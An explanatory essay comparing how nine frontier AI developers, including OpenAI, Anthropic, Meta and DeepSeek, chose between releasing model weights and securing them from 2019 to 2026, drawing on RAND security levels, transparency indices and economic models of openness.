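# Why frontier AI developers chose different security and openness postures

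## What a developer's posture is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For each model, they have to decide what to make public, and what to protect and how strongly. A developer's posture is its settled practice on both. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep the models on their own machines and sell access to them. Several developers have changed course since 2019.

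### Weights, and why a release is final

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with the file of weights can run and alter the model, which makes the file the most valuable thing most developers own. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy of the weights avoids those costs. They need only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

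An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its data and code are public. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's products or paid interface. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, because copies sit on machines it does not control and can be copied again. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that releases weights can no longer see who uses the model or for what. It also cannot withdraw a faulty version, since a correction works only if the people running the model install it. It cannot keep its safeguards in place either, because users can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of their own) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken the safeguards by accident. *The 2026 Singapore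 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, releases models openly, so these concessions run against its own interest. The two organizations qualify the concessions by saying that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them.

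### From closed to fully open

Between a model nobody outside the company can touch and one whose every component is public lie several intermediate steps. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six:

1. Fully closed: only the developer uses the model.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer widens access by degrees.
3. Hosted: outsiders use the model on the developer's site.
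4. Cloud or API: outsiders connect their own software to the model over an interface, usually for a fee.
5. Downloadable: outsiders can take the weights.
6. Fully open: weights, training data, code and documentation are all public.

The biggest change in control comes between the fourth step and the fifth. Through the fourth step, the developer keeps the model file, and an interface lets it enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut users off. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to Shevlane. From the fifth step on, the developer loses those powers. Downloadable models also vary in how much is released. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that most come with weights and architecture while the developer withholds other parts.

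Companies often call such models "open source", but the label is disputed. In software, the term means public code that anyone may use, change and pass on without restriction. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that developers also apply it to models whose licences limit commercial use, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral Large. The label can be worth money because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless users are charged for them.

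From here on, transparency means what a developer discloses about its models and practices (test results, training data, safety rules, accidents). It is separate from releasing weights, since a developer can release weights and explain very little, or withhold them and publish long accounts of its tests. Tse and colleagues rightly count outside scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, because researchers can probe a model they hold in ways that a paid interface does not allow. But researchers cannot learn from the weights alone what the developer trained the model on or which dangers it tested for.

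Selling access to a closed model exposes part of what its developer is trying to keep, because others can train their own models on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it requires enough answers but no stolen files. According to Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 28.8 million exchanges from its Claude models in six weeks. Alibaba denied it. Developers disagree about whether distillation itself is wrong. In a July 2026 open letter, signatories including Meta and Mistral defended it as a legitimate engineering method and asked for narrower remedies against unlawful extraction.

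### What security covers

Security means measures against the theft of weights and secrets, and limits on what staff may see and publish. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes by which someone could steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired or tampering with equipment before it arrives. Defending against one route does not close the others. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, but others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

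RAND then proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. The attack scales in the right-hand column come from RAND's definitions of those attackers.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
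| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Higher security levels hinder ordinary work more. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software built to prevent copying. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level.

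The developers' positions on this ladder are hard to establish. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and added that none of this is publicly stated. Outsiders can check within minutes whether a company has released a model's weights, but they have to judge its security mostly from its promises and the occasional breach.

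A company may want to guard its methods as well as its model weights. These methods are the design choices, training recipes and tricks for running models cheaply that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. The paper reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to use, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

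Methods are also much harder to protect. A weight file takes up terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, but a good idea may fit into a few sentences and is spread across code, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore focus mostly on compartmentalizing information, so that each employee knows only part of it. They set out five further levels for methods, parallel to those for weights. At the fourth, the company reviews what staff publish and restricts their foreign travel. The fifth includes living quarters on site. Some of the experts they consulted doubted that the upper levels are worth the damage to research. This disagreement was less about the facts than about how valuable the secrets are.

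### Two scales

It is tempting to place every developer on one line from open to secretive. Two invented firms show why that fails.

Alder posts the weights of each finished model for anyone to download, but it says nothing about its training data or recipe, splits its researchers into compartments, and has a lawyer read every paper before it is published. Sorrel has never released its weights. It secures its models at SL4 and sells access to them, but its scientists publish their architectures and training methods in full and discuss them freely at conferences.

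Whether Alder or Sorrel is more open depends on what the recipient needs. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers gets what it needs from Alder and nothing from Sorrel. A rival company with a large budget and its own engineers may well learn more from Sorrel, whose papers help it build its next model. Openness (what a developer gives out) and security (how hard it guards the rest) therefore need separate scales, and weights and methods can sit at different points on each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this when they describe an organisation that protects its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second.

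The security and openness scales are connected in places. RAND observed that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and published weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them. But a company that plans to release weights still has to guard them until it does. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cited concern Meta and Mistral, both better known for releasing weights openly.

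### The developers and the rival explanations

Nine developers supply the comparison:

- OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, sells access to its main GPT models and has released the weights of a few others.
- Google keeps its Gemini models closed and releases the weights of a smaller family, Gemma.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, sells access to Claude and keeps the weights private.
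- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sells access to its Grok models and has released the weights of some older versions.
- Mistral, a French start-up, offers some models with open weights and others on commercial terms.
- DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, releases the weights of its main models.
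- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen family, much of it open-weight.
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, develops the Kimi models and has released weights for its leading versions.

There are five competing explanations for these differences. In the business model explanation, a company that depends on paid access cannot give its model away, while one that earns its money elsewhere can treat a free model as a complement, a product whose low price helps sell another. In the competitive position explanation, posture depends on the frontier gap, the distance between a model and its best rival at release, because companies that trail give weights away to win users while companies that lead have something to sell. The third explanation is the founders' beliefs about openness and danger. The fourth is government, since states restrict, subsidise or press the companies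 under their power. In the threat explanation, developers close up in response to thefts, misuse and the dangers they foresee in their next models, sometimes using a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger protections.

The difficulty is that these explanations often predict the same thing, which the model of Qiu and colleagues happens to show rather well. They treat openness as a number ω between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public), and give the developer of a general-purpose model an income of

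(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × r

where r is the revenue the model finally generates, δ the share the developer can claim by charging for access, and ε the gain in reputation from openness. Against this they set its costs. Running a closed model is expensive, and a regulator may add a penalty for staying closed. Documenting a release and managing its risks also costs money, and that cost grows with both openness and the model's initial performance. In the solution without regulation, the better the model is to begin with, the more the developer tends to prefer keeping it closed. But a stronger model raises the revenue that openness forfeits and the cost of releasing it safely, and both push towards closure. Finding that the best models are closed therefore cannot tell us whether money or danger closed them.

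A good explanation has to pass two harder tests. First, it must predict which developers differ from one another, so a cause that all nine share doesn't help. For example, a weight release is as irreversible for Meta as for Anthropic, so irreversibility can't explain a difference between them. Second, it must predict when each developer changes, so every dated change of posture, or shift, needs a cause that changed at about the right time. Founders' beliefs may do well on the first test but badly on the second if the founders stayed the same while the policy changed. A change in the frontier gap could pass both, but only if the gap changed before the policy did.

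## What each developer did, 2019 to 2026

The nine developers have publicly changed posture at least eighteen times since 2019, and the table below shows those changes in order. Openness and security have separate columns, and a dash means the company announced no change. If a developer took the same step twice, one row lists both dates.

| No. | Date | Developer | What changed | Openness | Security |
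|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feb–Nov 2019 | OpenAI | Held back the full GPT-2, then released it in stages | More closed, then open | Tighter, then looser |
| 2 | Jun 2020 | OpenAI | Offered GPT-3 only through a paid interface | More closed | – |
| 3 | Feb 2023 | Meta | Gave LLaMA weights to approved researchers; a copy soon leaked | More open | Looser |
| 4 | Mar 2023 | OpenAI | Published a GPT-4 report without technical details | More closed | Tighter |
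| 5 | Jul 2023 | Meta | Let anyone download Llama 2 and most firms sell products built on it | More open | – |
| 6 | Feb 2024 | Google | Released Gemma weights beside the closed Gemini models | More open | – |
| 7 | Feb 2024 | Mistral | Sold Mistral Large without releasing its weights | More closed | – |
| 8 | Mar 2024, Aug 2025 | xAI | Released the weights of Grok-1, then of Grok 2.5 | More open | – |
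| 9 | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | Released R1 under a licence with almost no conditions | More open | – |
| 10 | May 2025 | Anthropic | Turned on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 | Unchanged | Tighter |
| 11 | Jul 2025, Jul 2026 | Moonshot | Released the weights of Kimi K2, then of Kimi K3 | More open | – |
| 12 | Aug 2025 | OpenAI | Released the weights of two gpt-oss models | More open | – |
| 13 | Dec 2025, Oct 2026 | Mistral | Released the weights of Large 3, then of Large 4 | More open | – |
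| 14 | Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | More closed | – |
| 15 | Apr 2026 | Meta | Launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights | More closed | – |
| 16 | Aug 2026 | Meta | Released the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer | More open | – |
| 17 | Sep 2026 | OpenAI | Kept GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers | More closed | Tighter |
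| 18 | Oct 2026 | Meta | Released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | More open | – |

OpenAI and Meta made ten of the eighteen shifts, five each, and both went back and forth. Only five rows have an entry for security. Companies announce weight releases publicly, while changes in how they guard secrets tend to come out late and through the press. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish and was holding some papers back for six months. In July 2025 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had split knowledge of sensitive projects among small groups of staff, moved some technology onto offline computers and put fingerprint checks on parts of its offices. Neither change has a row because neither has a firm starting date, and there are probably others that nobody has reported.

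### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In February 2019 it published a paper on the successor, GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion weights. It released only a version less than a tenth that size, citing fears of misuse. It also withheld the training data and training code. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

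OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. Its 2020 paper described the model's size, design and mix of training data in some detail, but outsiders had to apply for access to a paid interface. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI therefore closed its weights nearly three years before it closed its methods, so treating the two as one decision would misdate at least one of them.

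In August 2025 OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing the weights. The reported clampdown on staff access had come to light a month before the gpt-oss release, so OpenAI released some weights in the same summer that it became more guarded about its methods.

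Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, but it has changed how strictly it guards them and who may buy access. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying the third level of protections in its safety policy. These included limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure RAND had placed at SL4. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations.

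OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was milder than the one on Mythos. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, but it reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Row 17 has an entry for security because Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Both restrictions resemble the staged release of GPT-2, but anyone could eventually download GPT-2's weights, and neither company has offered to release the weights of Mythos or Astra at any stage.

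### Meta

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week, a copy of the weights was circulating on a public file-sharing network. In July Meta dropped the application process for most users. Anyone could download Llama 2 and build a commercial product on it, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission. Meta kept broadly the same terms through Llama 4 in April 2025.

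On 8 April 2026 Meta broke with its practice of releasing model weights by launching Muse Spark as a closed model. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* describes as a smaller open-weight model. On 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark itself, after just over six months in which its main line of models had been closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the released model as version 1.2.

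This openness was conditional. The licence has what Meta calls limited commercial terms, under which many developers, but presumably not all, can use the model for free. Before release, Meta gave the open version extra safety training and judged that it met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. On release day Meta had published a summary of its test results but not the full evaluation report, so outsiders could read that report only after the weights were public and could not be recalled.

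By the autumn of 2026 Meta was offering both open and closed models, as Google had done since 2024, rather than going back to releasing everything. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists Meta with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that launched twelve proprietary models between 7 October and 18 November. Meta released Muse Spark Open during the same period.

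### Google, xAI and Mistral

Google launched Gemini in December 2023 through its own products and a developer interface, with a technical report that disclosed little about the larger models' design. Two months later it released the weights of Gemma, a family of much smaller models. Google has kept this split between closed and open-weight models ever since, more consistently than any other company that releases both. Its newest flagships are closed. Amar Ujala lists four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) among the autumn's proprietary launches.

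xAI has released weights with a delay. It put out Grok-1, its first large model, in March 2024 under a permissive licence. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5 on stricter terms, by which time it was already selling Grok 4. The delay was about five months for Grok-1, which xAI had finished in October 2023, and about a year for Grok 2.5.

Mistral is the hardest developer to classify as open or closed. It released its first model in September 2023 with open weights and a permissive licence. In February 2024 it sold access to Mistral Large without releasing the weights. It released the weights of Large 2 in July 2024 for research, but businesses had to buy a licence to use them. Mistral kept the weights of Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released those of Large 3 under a permissive licence in December 2025.

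Mistral offered Large 4 in early October 2026 as a preview without the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, noted on 17 October that the weights were still missing. Mistral released them on 29 October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. It had trained the model further in those three weeks, so the released version was better than the preview. Anyone who classified companies as open or closed by their newest model during that time would have misclassified Mistral. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts models with promised but unreleased weights in a separate category.

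### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek had released model weights since 2023, and it released R1 in January 2025 on more open terms. It replaced its own licence, which listed forbidden uses, with a standard one that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, and it explicitly allowed distillation. It also published a paper on how it trained R1 but did not release the training data.

Alibaba has no row because it has both released model weights and run closed services for almost as long as it has made large models. It launched its assistant as a closed service in April 2023, released the weights of the first Qwen model that August, and has since released many Qwen models for download while selling its largest, the Max line, as a service.

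Moonshot, by contrast, changed its approach in July 2025, when it released the weights of Kimi K2 after keeping its main Kimi models closed. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, according to Lambert, and the company has continued to release open weights as its models have improved.

For a time, the Chinese releases as a group were well ahead of the Western ones. Lambert estimated in October 2026 that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American start-up Reflection. He counted models from many companies, including several outside the nine, so the figure describes a national pattern rather than any one developer's record.

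### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026 the strongest models were still closed. The engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps an index fixed so that he can compare models released years apart. On 3 December the top closed model on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points and the top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, which summarises a Japanese article on his work. In September, Mozilla found four closed models at the top of a different index and four open ones directly behind them.

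Three of the nine developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral) had open weights for their leading models, and Anthropic had released none. The other five released the weights of some models but not others. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Other companies were also moving towards openness. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo and reported that it beat every other American open-weight model, including Muse Spark Open, on all seven coding tests the company published. Amazon chose which results to publish, but if they hold up, Meta's claim to have the best American open-weight model lasted less than seven weeks.

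In August 2026, Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of AI models. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source.

### What companies disclose about weight security

Two studies have tried to quantify what companies guard and how much they explain, but both score only what companies disclose. A company that protects its weights well scores zero if it discloses nothing, while a company can score full marks by publicly describing a weak system.

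*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including one to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights. The researchers used the wording of the commitments to break them into thirty yes-or-no questions, then looked for public evidence dated up to 31 December 2024. They accepted only what a company had published about itself, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

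Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

| Company | Described how it secures weights | Described an insider-threat programme | Described limiting access to staff who need it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
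| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |

With only three questions, a single sentence on a company's website can add 33 points to its score. Anthropic's lead over Google may reflect better security, or it may mean that Anthropic published its security standard while Google kept its own internal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a company may have good reasons for keeping such details private. But they point out that at least one company met each test, so some disclosure must be safe.

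Meta's zero needs the same caution. The commitment also covered unreleased weights, which Meta holds before every launch, so the zero doesn't follow simply from Meta's practice of giving weights away, though its best-known models were free to download by 2024. Meta scored 67% over all thirty questions, level with Amazon, so the zero reflects a gap in one area rather than a general refusal to explain itself. Several of the other zeros mean less, because those companies build few models of their own.

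The paper also gives two conflicting averages. Its introduction gives 17% and counts Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while its score tables give Palantir full marks and an average of 23%. The text repeats the 23% figure once, next to a statement that eleven companies scored zero. The 17% figure fits that statement, since three scores of 67%, two of 33% and eleven zeros average 17%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores of any of the nine developers. The bigger gap for comparing their postures is that the study covers only the four that signed the commitments (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta), leaving out xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies.

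### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The second study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers more of the nine developers, omitting only Moonshot. It scores thirteen companies on a hundred yes-or-no questions about their main model, including its training data, design and risks, and how the company monitors use after release. Seven companies filled in a report themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers collected public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer, agreeing 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

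The average final score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Six companies appeared in all three editions. Meta had the highest score of the six in 2023, but it lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025 and came last among them. Mistral's score fell the most that year, by 37 points, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

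Much of that fall comes from changes in the test. Only nine of the hundred questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, fifty-five were new, and the researchers made several of the rest harder to satisfy. The number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from fourteen to seven. Mistral was among those that stopped, which must account for some of its drop, because companies can disclose unpublished information in their reports. Meta did submit a report, so its decline is harder to attribute to the test, though it too faced the harder questions. Wan and colleagues found cases of companies withholding what they had once disclosed. Still, the change from 2024 to 2025 is too uncertain to show that any one developer's posture shifted in that period. Comparisons between companies within 2025 are more reliable.

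In 2025, some companies that released weights scored high and others scored low. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release their main models, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more users, averaged 30. Four closed developers in the middle band (Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI) averaged about 40, a figure derived from the published group averages.

The kinds of company differ more in what they explain than in their totals. The table gives the percentage of questions each developer answered adequately in five of the areas.

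| Developer and model | Weights public | Size, design and origins | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | 75 | 44 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 75 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 29 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 25 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 57 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 | 43 |
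| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 43 |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 71 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three developers that release weights describe their models fairly well and their models' dangers poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic do the reverse. This is partly because anyone with the weight file can work out a model's size and much of its design, so its developer gives up little by documenting them. But keeping weights closed does not by itself lead a developer to document risks, as the results for xAI and Mistral show. The percentages are coarse because each rests on only four to nine questions. One more adequate answer about a model's size, design and origins would add 25 points.

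The scores also describe each company's main model as of May 2025, so they don't cover gpt-oss, Muse Spark or the restricted releases of 2026. Mistral appears as a closed developer because its score is for Medium 3.

One of the hundred questions, on whether a company discloses measures against the theft or unauthorised release of its weights, overlaps with Wang and colleagues' study. Eight of the thirteen companies now disclose such measures, including Anthropic and Google. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the Index itself, since some companies disclosed their measures in response to it. Those companies may have had the measures in place all along.

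## The business model explanation

The most obvious explanation for the differences between developers is that a company's willingness to release its models depends on whether it sells them. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for the use of their models, so publishing the weights would let customers use the models without paying them. Meta earns almost all its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to invest in research, whereas it would for a closed provider (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On this view, Meta and Anthropic would swap postures if they swapped sources of income, so the difference between them need not mean that Meta is more generous or Anthropic more cautious.

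### Why a company would give a product away

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why a profit-seeking company would publish software it had paid people to write. They compared it to giving away razors to sell blades. They argued that a release makes sense if it raises the company's profit on a complement, something else it sells, by more than the profit it gives up on the software. They thought the temptation was greatest for companies that are too small to sell the software successfully or far behind the market leader, because they give up very little profit.

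The same argument applies to AI. To use a weight file, people also need computing power to run the model, software around it and staff who can adapt it. They care about the total cost, so if the model is free, they can spend more on the rest, which benefits the companies that sell it. A company that sells the rest and also owns a model can therefore benefit by releasing its weights. It has already paid for the training and copying the file costs almost nothing, so the main cost is the revenue it gives up by not charging for the model.

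Cloud companies sell a direct complement to free AI models, the computers needed to run them. Meta's complement is less direct. Cheap AI tools help people make more posts and advertisements, which bring money to Facebook and Instagram regardless of who made the tools. In his 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg stressed two other benefits. Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre equipment designs, because suppliers standardised on them, and he expected something similar from Llama. He also wanted to keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed model the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

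Two companies with the same model can reach opposite conclusions about whether to release its weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that an advertiser and a seller of model access each own an identical trained model. Releasing the weights raises a company's profit on its other products by 1%. It also saves the company $100 million a year, because outsiders improve the software for running the model. But it cuts the company's profit from selling access by three-quarters, because other firms can then host the same model for less.

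| Yearly figures | Advertiser | Seller of access |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on other products before release | $40 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit on model access before release | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Gain on other products | +$400 million | +$10 million |
| Savings from outside improvements | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Lost profit on access | −$150 million | −$3 billion |
| Net effect of release | +$350 million | −$2.89 billion |

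The advertiser should release the model only while its access profit is small. Once that profit passes about $670 million a year, the three-quarters it would lose by releasing the model exceeds the $500 million it would gain, so it should stop, even if its advertising business hasn't changed. The seller might still release a much weaker model. If that cost it 1% of its access profit ($40 million) and brought half the gains ($55 million), it would come out slightly ahead. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss fit this pattern, since both companies kept selling stronger models.

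### Openness as a way to keep customers

The example covers a single year and leaves out what customers learn during it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model of that learning, with three companies and two periods. In the first period, an established developer sets the fee for its hosted model and decides how open to make it. A customer adapts the model into a product for the public, as the coding company Cursor does with models from several developers. In the second period, a newcomer offers a rival model at a low fee, and the customer chooses between the two.

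Xu and colleagues treat openness as a single number covering weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. More of it makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the customer does more adapting, the product attracts more use and the developer collects more in fees. The drawback comes in the second period, when the customer can reuse the same published designs and tools to adapt the newcomer's model. What holds the customer back is experience. Its staff have learned how the first model behaves and where it fails, and in the basic version of the theory none of that knowledge helps with another model. The customer stays if

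k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the effort the customer put into adapting the first model, k is how much that experience cuts its later costs, and η is how open the developer was in the first period. The left side measures the advantage of staying and the right side measures how much the developer's own disclosures help the newcomer.

Under this condition, the developer has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The openness figures below come from applying their formulas to one of their illustrative sets of values, in which full openness is 1.5.

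| Strategy | Strength of customers' experience (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Below 0.19 | High | 1.5 | Leaves |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | High | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| Dominate | Above 0.24 | Low | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Stays |

When experience counts for little, the developer could keep the customer only by being very closed, which would lose it too much current income. It therefore opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer go. When experience counts for more, the later fees become worth protecting, and openness drops by almost four-fifths. As experience counts for still more, the customer becomes harder to tempt away, so the developer can open up a little. Eventually it does better by cutting its fee as well. The low fee increases use, which builds enough experience to keep the customer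 even though the developer is much more open and the newcomer benefits from that.

Openness therefore falls and then rises, which would explain how two companies that both sell access can take opposite postures. Xu and colleagues also consider a developer that owns its customer and runs only its own model. This developer chooses full openness because it benefits from cheaper adaptation and has no customer to lose. Meta was close to this case in the Llama years, when its own apps were the model's most important use.

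None of this has been tested empirically. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's and OpenAI's changes of course as reasons to treat openness as a strategic choice, but they do not test their theory against these cases. They warn that low fees, generous openness and loyal customers would not prove that a developer was following Dominate, since better models or good marketing could produce the same pattern. They propose, but do not run, an experiment that would give teams different amounts of practice with one model and then measure what it costs each team to adapt that model and a rival's to a new task.

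Two of the paper's assumptions also matter for the nine developers. It assumes that the competing models are about equally capable, which removes the frontier gap from the problem, and that the developer controls the price of its hosted service, which is doubtful once other firms can host the same weights. The curve also compares markets that differ in how much experience matters. It does not predict that any one company will close and later reopen, so Meta's history resembles it only superficially.

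### Meta's reasons, 2023 to 2026

Meta's stated reasons for releasing its models have changed more often than its main business has. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, a few months after the first LLaMA leaked, it argued that outside developers would find and fix problems quickly. Its statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), added that Meta's own teams could learn from them and improve its tools, so the safety argument also described a way to save money. That month Zuckerberg told investors that large cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta part of the revenue, which was the purpose of the licence's special terms for the biggest firms. A year later he argued that selling access to its models was not Meta's business.

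That argument had weakened by the summer of 2025. In April Meta had opened a free trial of a hosted interface to Llama. In June it spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work (*Life After Llama*). On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in a letter that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He gave no commercial reason, but Fortune's account of the letter did: an open release lets rivals copy, adapt and cheapen a company's core technology.

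Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Anyone could use it free in Meta's app, and selected business partners received an API preview. Meta did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. Zuckerberg still promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

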